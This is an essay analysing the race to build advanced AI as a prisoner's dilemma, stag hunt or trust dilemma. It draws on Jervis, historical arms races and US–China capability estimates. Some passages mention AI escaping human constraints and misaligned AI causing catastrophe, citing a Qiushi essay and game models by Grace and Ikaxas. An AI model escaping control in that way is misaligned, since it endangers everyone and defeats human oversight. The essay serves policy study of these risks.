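# The prisoner's dilemma in AI development and the defensive case for building advanced AI

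## What the dilemma says

The prisoner's dilemma is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two players can each cooperate or refuse. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both refuse than if they both cooperate. Politicians, company executives and researchers often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence in these terms, with the leading companies and governments as the players. Each player can build (push on towards more powerful AI) or restrain (hold back).

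Many of them profess to want a slower pace and build all the same, for a reason they present as defensive. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, describe the version that concerns the United States and China. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do. If both governments think that the benefits of reaching it first outweigh the risks, each has a reason to accelerate, out of fear that caution would give the other a decisive advantage. Spelled out in full, the defensive argument has five premises:

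1. A rival will build advanced AI whatever one's own side does.
2. The first to build it gains an advantage that the other side cannot recover.
3. Only comparable AI can defend against advanced AI.
4. Losing the race is worse than the danger that one's own building adds.
5. No side can trust an agreement to restrain.

Premise 1 is that if one side stops alone, someone else will still build the technology. Premise 5 is about stopping together, and is needed because a rival who would ignore a unilateral halt might still accept a bargain. Premises 2 and 3 are the reasons coming second would be so bad. If the laggard could catch up in a year, it would suffer only a commercial setback, and if it could blunt the leader's advantage with patched software, vaccines and ordinary armies, the harm would be minor. Premise 4 compares two dangers, and is the only premise that counts building the technology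 oneself as a danger. A government that simply wanted to dominate its neighbours would not need this argument, which is meant for people who would rather not be racing.

### The game and its payoffs

The dilemma is easiest to see in an arms race, though AI competition as a whole is broader than that. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend not to call it an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon, but they agree that a race in its military uses could be part of the competition.

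Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon without knowing what the other has decided. Building it lowers a state's payoff by 3, in whatever units the states use to measure their interests. A state that has the weapon alone can extract concessions worth 5 from the other, but if both have it, neither can extract anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard names for the four possible payoffs. The temptation, T, is the payoff to a state that builds alone, here 5 − 3 = 2. The reward, R, is the payoff to each state when neither builds, here 0. The punishment, P, is the payoff to each when both build, here −3. The sucker's payoff, S, is the payoff to a state that doesn't build when the other does, here −5. In each cell below, one's own payoff comes first and the rival's second.

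| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Own side restrains | R, R (0, 0) | S, T (−5, 2) |
| Own side builds | T, S (2, −5) | P, P (−3, −3) |

If the rival holds back, building yields 2 and holding back yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −3 and holding back yields −5. Building is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The same is true for the rival, so both build and end at −3, although both could have had 0 by holding back.

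That outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither side gains by changing its own move alone. A state that gave up its weapon while the other kept one would fall from −3 to −5. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because either state could rise from 0 to 2 by arming alone. The dilemma does not require malice or misunderstanding. Each state needs to know only its own payoffs, and a sincere conversation beforehand would not change them.

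Two mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game at RAND in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. Many accounts, including that of Abraham and colleagues, also credit Tucker with the name, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now calls that a probable mistake and traces the name's first use in print to Luce and Raiffa in 1957.

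### Four neighbouring games

The dilemma depends on the order of the four payoffs, T > R > P > S, and fairly small changes to the story change that order and produce a different game. The orderings below follow the list in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025), which calls chicken by its other name, snowdrift. The numbers come from the weapon example, with one feature changed at a time.

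| Game | Order of payoffs | Change to the example | T, R, P, S | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | None | 2, 0, −3, −5 | Build, whatever the other does |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | A lone weapon brings its owner only 2, though it still costs the victim 5 | −1, 0, −3, −5 | Whatever the other does, do the same |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | If both build, the risk of war costs each a further 4 | 2, 0, −7, −5 | Whatever the other does, do the opposite |
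| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | The weapon's technology also earns each builder 4 in trade | 6, 0, 1, −5 | Build, and be glad that both did |
| Harmony | R > S > T > P | A lone weapon extracts concessions worth only 1 | −2, 0, −3, −1 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), opens its account of why states arm with this story. Hunters who work together will trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and the best one, but mutual defection is an equilibrium too. A hunter who suspects that a companion will chase a rabbit does better to chase one first, and voicing the suspicion makes the others more likely to run. The players' problem is that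 they lack assurance about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, even perfect assurance would not help, because a side that knew its rival would hold back would gain even more by building.

In chicken, mutual building is the worst result for both sides, so a side that is certain its rival will build does best not to build, and "they will build it anyway" becomes a reason to stop. Deadlock and harmony are hardly dilemmas. Players in deadlock may talk about restraint, but they prefer the race to a mutual halt and would gain nothing from a treaty. In harmony, each side restrains itself regardless of what the other intends.

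The five premises establish only part of the prisoner's dilemma ordering. Premise 4 is P > S, meaning that if the rival builds, it is better to build too. That rules out chicken and harmony. But the premises do not include T > R, the claim that one's own side would rather race ahead of a restrained rival than join it in restraint. Jervis notes that the prisoner's dilemma contains both offensive and defensive incentives to defect. The defensive argument depends only on the defensive ones, and someone who builds purely for protection has the preferences of a player in a stag hunt.

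Someone who prefers mutual restraint can still end up building. The Stanford Encyclopedia works through a case in which only one player has a dominant strategy. If the rival has the payoffs of the original example (2, 0, −3, −5) and one's own side has those of the stag hunt (−1, 0, −3, −5), the rival builds regardless. Knowing this, one's own side compares −3 for building with −5 for refraining and builds too. Both end up at −3, though both would have preferred 0. The defensive argument is most respectable in this case, where a reluctant builder faces an eager one, but it depends on the rival really being eager. If the rival has the same stag-hunt payoffs and also believes its opponent is eager, the two will race only because of those beliefs. Which game the AI race resembles is a separate question with its own literature.

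Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum that shows how easily planners can overlook the option of mutual restraint. It considered whether Britain should build a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money without improving its position. The memorandum concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice. It never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

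### The security dilemma

Jervis's paper is best known for its account of the security dilemma, in which states that want only to be left alone come to threaten each other. People can protect their homes without endangering anyone else, for example by putting bars on the windows, but states have fewer such options. Many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe and provoke them to respond. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy also threatened any country with colonies, trade or a coast to raid. Even leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors, so a trustworthy rival may become dangerous later, which is one basis for premise 5.

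In Jervis's view, the strongest driver of the dilemma is how badly a state fares when it is exploited, the payoff S. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other side does before responding, but one that could not must act on the first ambiguous sign. The American dispute over the hydrogen bomb centred on this point. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to withstand a Soviet lead. The programme's advocates answered: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." With advanced AI in place of the bomb, that sentence would summarise premises 2 and 4, which together make S so low that waiting looks reckless.

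According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is the offence–defence balance, or how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend. If a state can offset each dollar its neighbour spends on attack with less than a dollar of defence, both can feel secure at modest cost, and each round of arming provokes a smaller response than the last. If attack is cheaper, the responses grow. If striking first brings an advantage, a crisis pushes even peaceful states towards war. What states believe about the balance matters as much as the balance itself. In 1914 the European powers thought that the attacker had the advantage and rushed to mobilise, but trenches and machine guns had given it to the defender. Jervis argues that if the generals had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead.

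The other variable is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Jervis gives this one more weight, because an advantage for the defence only softens the dilemma, while a clear difference between the two kinds of arms nearly abolishes it. A peaceful state can then buy only defensive arms, and its neighbours can see that it has done so and will have warning if it starts to buy offensive ones. A ban on weapons useful for attack also becomes an obvious treaty for the two sides to sign.

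His example is nuclear missiles. Land-based missiles could destroy the other side's cities in retaliation or its missiles in a first strike, so each new one made the other side less safe, whatever it was built for. Missiles on submarines could also retaliate, but they were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and were no use for finding other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without creating a military need for the other to respond.

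Jervis combines the two variables into four cases. When defence has the advantage and defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, states are doubly safe. When attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, peaceful states behave like aggressors because attacking is the best way to keep what they have. When the weapons look alike but defence has the advantage, the dilemma remains but is milder. Jervis thinks this case comes closest to most of history. When attack has the advantage but the weapons can be told apart, visible preparations at least give states some warning.

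### Why AI is hard to sort

On the second variable, AI resembles the land-based missile. A model that can find a flaw in a program gives its user the knowledge both to repair the flaw and to exploit it, and which one happens may depend on a line of instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities and may shift the balance between attacker and defender unpredictably. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should deliberately build AI agents able to break into their own systems, because only such agents can anticipate AI attackers at the scale on which they will operate. That may well be sound advice for a network administrator, but a foreign government that sees these agents being built has little way of knowing whether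 they will be used only for defense.

*Dual-use security dilemma and the U.S.-China AI technology race*, an Oxford thesis, uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily a state can separate a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. The thesis argues that when this is difficult, states adopt competitive measures to protect themselves against possible military use. Abraham and colleagues also apply Jervis's work to AGI. They argue that when neither side can determine the other's capabilities and intentions, each escalates to avoid being exploited.

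Jervis conceded that almost no weapon is useful only for attack, but thought the practical question was whether attack or defence is its main use. *Deception and Detection* (Maschmeyer, 2025) argues that AI favours defence in cyber conflict, because attackers need creative deception, which AI models do poorly, while defenders need pattern recognition, which they do very well. The claim about deception could soon be out of date, since the technology is changing fast. Even if it holds, it bears mainly on Jervis's first variable, whether attack or defence has the advantage. It would place AI in the milder of his two cases where weapons look alike, but would not make a defensive model any easier to recognise from abroad. The answer may also differ between fields. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which finds that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and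 that AI may widen it.

In that milder case, Jervis thought states that could not judge a neighbour's intentions from the kind of arms it bought could still judge them from the amount. AI weakens this evidence too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Spending is a poor substitute for a count, because a data centre built to sell a commercial service can also train or run a model for an army.

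## The belief that a rival will build it anyway

The belief that a rival will build it anyway matters most to people who would rather not build. People who name a rival as their reason for building imply that they would stop if the rival did, as in a stag hunt. Their case therefore depends on what they know about that rival.

### From Google to China

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message from the court record of Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and that December they and several others founded OpenAI.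 Musk also feared Google, which had bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. In a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes, he wrote that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news".

By 2024 China had replaced Google as the rival in this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the passage as the essence of the view it rejects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead by building quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace, but only to the extent that American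 companies' lead allows. If they slow down by more than that, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party that have not slowed down "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

Donald Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" on 29 September 2026, when he and the heads of several AI companies announced a voluntary safety accord, IANS reported. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks. Three days earlier, Trump had refused to slow AI development because "we're leading China by a lot", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Altman and Amodei described building as the lesser evil, whereas Trump described a lead he wanted to keep. The five premises leave out this preference for racing ahead of a restrained rival.

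The argument can still hold when one rival replaces another, because it requires only one that will build the technology. If ten organisations could build it and each had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would hold back would be only 35 per cent. In practice, their choices are far from independent, since each watches what the others do.

### Reasons to build without a rival

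Someone with other reasons to build might carry on even if every rival stopped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list one such reason, the hope of benefits. If AGI that did what its makers intended could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, it would be better to have it sooner than later, even if there were only one developer.

Money is another motive. In September 2017 OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the company's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create one, but also feared that the control Musk was demanding would let him do the same. In the same email they admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They were writing in private to people who knew the facts, so there is little reason to doubt either motive.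 Companies now have far more at stake. The Standard's editorial *Guardrails for the machine age* describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma over market dominance and coming stock-market listings, made worse by rivalry between Washington and Beijing.

Some prominent advocates of the race have acted in ways that are hard to reconcile with the fear they express. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that with the United States only six to nine months ahead of China, "every month counts". Yet, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out, he pushed to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said China is "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips. He argues that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. His position is coherent,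 but it treats the race as a competition for customers, and someone who feared a Chinese superintelligence would hardly want to supply the hardware for it.

People can profit from a true belief, so none of this makes premise 1 false. But if the rival offered to stop, a purely defensive builder would accept, while one also building for profit or glory might find reasons to doubt the offer.

### What China is trying to do

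China's official plans are mostly about putting AI to use. A 2017 plan did set the goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which many Americans read as a declaration of a race. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030, adoption targets that a country could meet with models well behind the best.

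Chinese companies are more ambitious. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Still, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese idea of AGI, different from Silicon Valley's, in which intelligence has to develop through contact with the physical world. In this account, the push for AGI comes from below, from researchers short of computing power, and is only gradually gaining influence in Beijing.

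Spending figures help test these statements, because a crash programme would be expensive. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. The comparison omits Chinese state money. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* cites an estimate that government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, but that averages about $8 billion a year. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. A secret Chinese project on the scale of the largest American ones would have to take most of its chips from companies that already have too few.

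Chinese officials also say they fear losing control of AI. In September 2026, the day after the authorities released a new version of their AI safety framework, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" (Rediff, *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance*, 2026). The strongest statement came in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance", 2026). The essay warns that frontier models, the most capable of their time, already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

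The essay calls for fully releasing AI's value to the "real economy" and giving industry room to experiment, not for slowing down. It blames "individual countries" for export controls that split the global supply chain. It proposes starting cooperation in areas such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, then moving to harder subjects as trust grows. jacquesthibs notes that some readers doubt the essay marks a change of policy. The warning may well be sincere, but a government that wanted to escape export controls would have reason to publish much the same text.

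Each side can find statements by the other that confirm its fears, but Beijing has clearer evidence that the US is racing than Washington has that China is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation of a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could make it easier to find and "weaponize" software flaws. The Chinese state outlet Global Times' *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* dismisses the "China AI threat" as hype that serves as a pretext for chip controls.

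There is little public evidence that the Chinese state is already racing towards superintelligence. The weaker claim that Chinese companies would keep building if American ones stopped tomorrow is much easier to support, and it is enough for the defensive argument if those companies could make a lot of progress on their own.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Several organisations have tried to measure the gap. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports. The British government's AI Security Institute looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* gives its findings. Arena asks users to choose between two models'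 answers. The company Artificial Analysis has its own index, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives recent scores.

| Measurement | Period | Position of the best Chinese models | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Since 2023 | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Arena | March 2026 | Score 2.7 per cent lower | CIW |
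| US government tests | May 2026 | About 8 months behind | The Decoder |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind, against 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | NDTV |
| Artificial Analysis index | November 2026 | 47 points against 65 | Tom's Hardware |

The figure of 2.7 per cent, which led to headlines about China closing the gap, means very little because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero point and only the difference between two scores matters. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one 1,464, so users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. This lead is real but modest, and it reflects what users like, which may have little to do with the most dangerous abilities.

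The estimates of the gap in months are fairly close, but they differ on whether it is growing. The American government's report found that it was widening, the British one that it was narrowing, and Artificial Analysis that it was steady. One release can change the rankings. Associated Press notes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could now grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made their models harder to copy.

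Those two causes weaken premise 1's claim that a rival will build advanced AI anyway. According to 80,000 Hours, American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. China's own computing power would put it about 13 months behind the United States. It makes up much of the difference through distillation, which means asking a stronger model millions of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation. If the estimate is right, part of China's speed comes from copying American models, and its progress would slow if there were no new ones to copy.

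Suppose American companies have a seven-month lead and stop for a year. If Chinese companies kept up their current speed, they would end the year five months ahead. If they managed only half that speed without American models to learn from, they would still be a month behind. Amodei's limit on slowing down assumes they would keep close to their current speed. Their actual speed in a pause is unknown, and it matters more to his argument than the size of the gap.

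Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, doubts that any measurement would reassure Washington. When Qian asked people there how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Given evidence that Chinese models were behind, they worried about China's engineers, electricity or data instead. Qian thinks people who fear losing mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn it into useful computation. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

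### The German bomb and the missile gap

American officials have made both mistakes before. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began as a race against Nazi Germany. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938 and some of the world's best physicists still worked in Germany. But in 1942, the year the American project grew to industrial scale, German authorities decided against a full-scale bomb effort. The Allies did not know this until late 1944, when an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a weapon.

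Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, joined the bomb project solely for defensive reasons, because he believed that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. When he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb, he asked to leave, and he was gone by the end of 1944. He is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalled asking others why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped that it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

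Rotblat also wrote that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had said at a dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Groves testified similarly at a government hearing in 1954, saying that within about two weeks of taking charge he had come to see Russia as the enemy and had run the project on that basis. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test took place in July. By then the project had acquired other purposes, and only Rotblat had changed his mind because of the news that Germany, its original rival, had dropped out.

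In the "missile gap", the rival was real but much weaker than Americans feared. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to estimate how many long-range nuclear missiles it would soon have. In August 1958 they judged that it had the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but could not publish his evidence. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 campaign.

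By September 1961, satellite photographs had led the agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and later accounts put the true number at about four. The United States already had several times as many missiles, but it still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal, and that the Soviet Union had in turn reacted to the American build-up. The analysts of 1958 had treated what Soviet factories could make as a forecast of what they would make. Qian objects to similar reasoning when people treat China's electricity supply as a measure of its AI.

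### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Sometimes the suspicious side is right. The United States unilaterally gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other countries in signing a treaty banning them. The treaty did not provide for inspections. Within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and went on to employ tens of thousands of people in the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992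 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet Union kept building biological weapons for nearly two decades after signing a ban, while the United States held back. The case is good evidence for premise 1 and for the distrust of agreements in premise 5. It is weaker evidence that the United States should have built such weapons too. American leaders had judged that a country with nuclear weapons gained little from biological ones, and the Soviet programme never gave the Soviet Union leverage over the United States. Being cheated was dangerous but survivable, whereas those who fear a Chinese superintelligence think that being cheated over AI would not be survivable. Their claim depends on how large an advantage superintelligence would give, and the Soviet case provides little evidence about that.

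Biopreparat secretly developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention. Its deputy head, Ken Alibek, later wrote that he had taken for granted that the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind only after visiting their abandoned facilities in December 1991.

### How the belief makes itself true

A country's mistaken belief that its rival is building advanced AI can lead the rival to build it. If the country starts a programme to protect itself, the rival may respond with one of its own. The first country then has proof that its rival is building, but cannot tell from that proof that its own programme was the cause.

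The Manhattan Project was aimed at Germany, but it helped to start the Soviet bomb project that Americans would fear for the next forty years. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that research on fission had vanished from Western journals. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb. Among AI companies, an attempt to forestall one rival similarly left the field with several. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from building advanced AI first. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", and the following April the company merged its two main AI laboratories to speed up their work. By then former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and Musk was setting up his own competitor. Google might have sped up even without OpenAI.

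Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum base their argument on this effect. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they doubt that any opponent is, and they argue that one's own choice affects the odds. Their payoffs are 4 for building alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual building and 0 for restraining alone. They intend only the order of these numbers to matter, but the values can be used to calculate how large the effect would have to be for restraint to have the higher expected payoff. Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds if one's own side restrains, and *r* the chance that it builds if one's own side builds.

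- Restraint is worth 3(1 − *q*) on average.
- Building is worth 4(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 4 − 3*r*.

Restraint is the better choice when *r* − *q* is greater than one third, meaning that building would raise the chance of the rival building by more than 33 percentage points. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that *r* and *q* are equal, in which case building is always the better choice.

Supporters of building reply, with good reason, that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. A country that builds against an imaginary rival wastes money and perhaps starts a race, but it might lose its independence for good if it trusts a rival who is secretly building. If building would make the rival certain to build too, then building is worth 1. With the original numbers, restraint is better as long as the chance that the rival builds anyway is below two thirds. If restraining alone is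 worth −20 instead of 0, that chance has to be below about 9 per cent. Few people could be that sure of a foreign government, especially after the Soviet deception.

The size of the other mistake is also open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention but set aside the possibility that the dangers of a race, including human extinction, are worse than a rival's victory. If mutual building is worth −15 because it could end in disaster for both sides, restraint is again the better choice even when the chance that the rival builds anyway is as high as 78 per cent.

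## When the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not

Misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could harm the side that built it as much as its rival, whereas an ordinary weapon mainly endangers its owner's enemies. If this shared danger is large enough, a side gains nothing by building while its rival holds back, and the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. This does not settle premise 4, the claim that losing the race is worse than the danger a side adds by building, because that premise is about what to do when the rival is building.

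### Grace's three races

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses three simple games to argue that AI development need not be an arms race. In the arms race, a side loses 1 by building, and takes 10 from the other if it builds alone. In the "suicide race", a side also loses 1 by building, but if either side builds, both lose everything they have, worth 10 each. In the "safety-or-suicide race", building has a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the ordinary arms race resumes, so the payoffs are halfway between those of the other two games.

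| Game | T | R | P | S | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Build, whatever the other does |
| Safety-or-suicide race | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Whatever the other does, do the same |
| Suicide race | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Restrain, whatever the other does |

With these numbers, the arms race becomes a stag hunt when the chance of destruction reaches 45 per cent. At 90 per cent, restraint becomes the better choice even if the rival builds. Grace acknowledged that the numbers were invented, and claimed only that knowing a rival exists isn't enough to tell which of the three games is being played.

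In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace compared AI to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might run, and that it would be better to run first because Bob is clumsier. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), also by Grace, answers the common retort that the companies are obviously racing. Cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates are racing too, but their hurry is no evidence that the horses contain treasure. A rival's speed supports premise 1, that the rival will build anyway, but it doesn't show whether keeping up is in anyone's interest.

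### The chance of catastrophe at which the game changes

A philosophy teacher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Ikaxas put the same idea into a formula. In the model of Ikaxas (2026), in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, nothing happens if neither side builds, and both get 0. If one side builds, it reaches superintelligence first. With probability *p* it loses control of its AI, and both sides suffer a catastrophe with the payoff *D*, a large negative number. Otherwise the winner gets *W* and the loser gets *L*, which is negative because the winner dominates it. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning. The four payoffs are therefore:

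- T = (1 − *p*)*W* + *pD*
- R = 0
- P = (1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2 + *pD*
- S = (1 − *p*)*L* + *pD*

A side whose rival restrains is tempted to build only if T is greater than 0. The two are equal when (1 − *p*)*W* = *p*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss without its minus sign. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p*\* = *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

Ikaxas assumes that the loser loses as much as the winner gains (*L* = −*W*). The game is then a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

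| Chance of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 per cent | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

Ikaxas was replying to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates. Ash had argued that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build a bomb without using it, whereas building AGI and using it are the same act. A side that holds back therefore cannot retaliate, and Ash concluded that an agreement to hold back makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The formula gives 50 per cent only if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Ikaxas notes that Amodei and Musk have each put the danger at 10 per cent or more, which would be at or above the threshold under the first set of numbers.

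Yet mutual building is an equilibrium on both sides of the threshold. At 20 per cent, a side whose rival builds gets −1.8 if it builds too and −2.6 if it doesn't. In general, P exceeds S by (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. The term *pD* cancels because a rival who builds exposes both sides to the same risk of catastrophe, whether or not the other builds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from a similar cancellation that players will race even when they expect to be worse off for it. Musk's conduct fits this pattern. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he has called AI a fundamental risk to human civilisation but has indicated that he is taking part because others would build superintelligence without him.

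So premise 4 still holds, but above the threshold an agreement becomes more valuable because neither side would want to break it first. Ikaxas concludes that the hard part is verification and assurance. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

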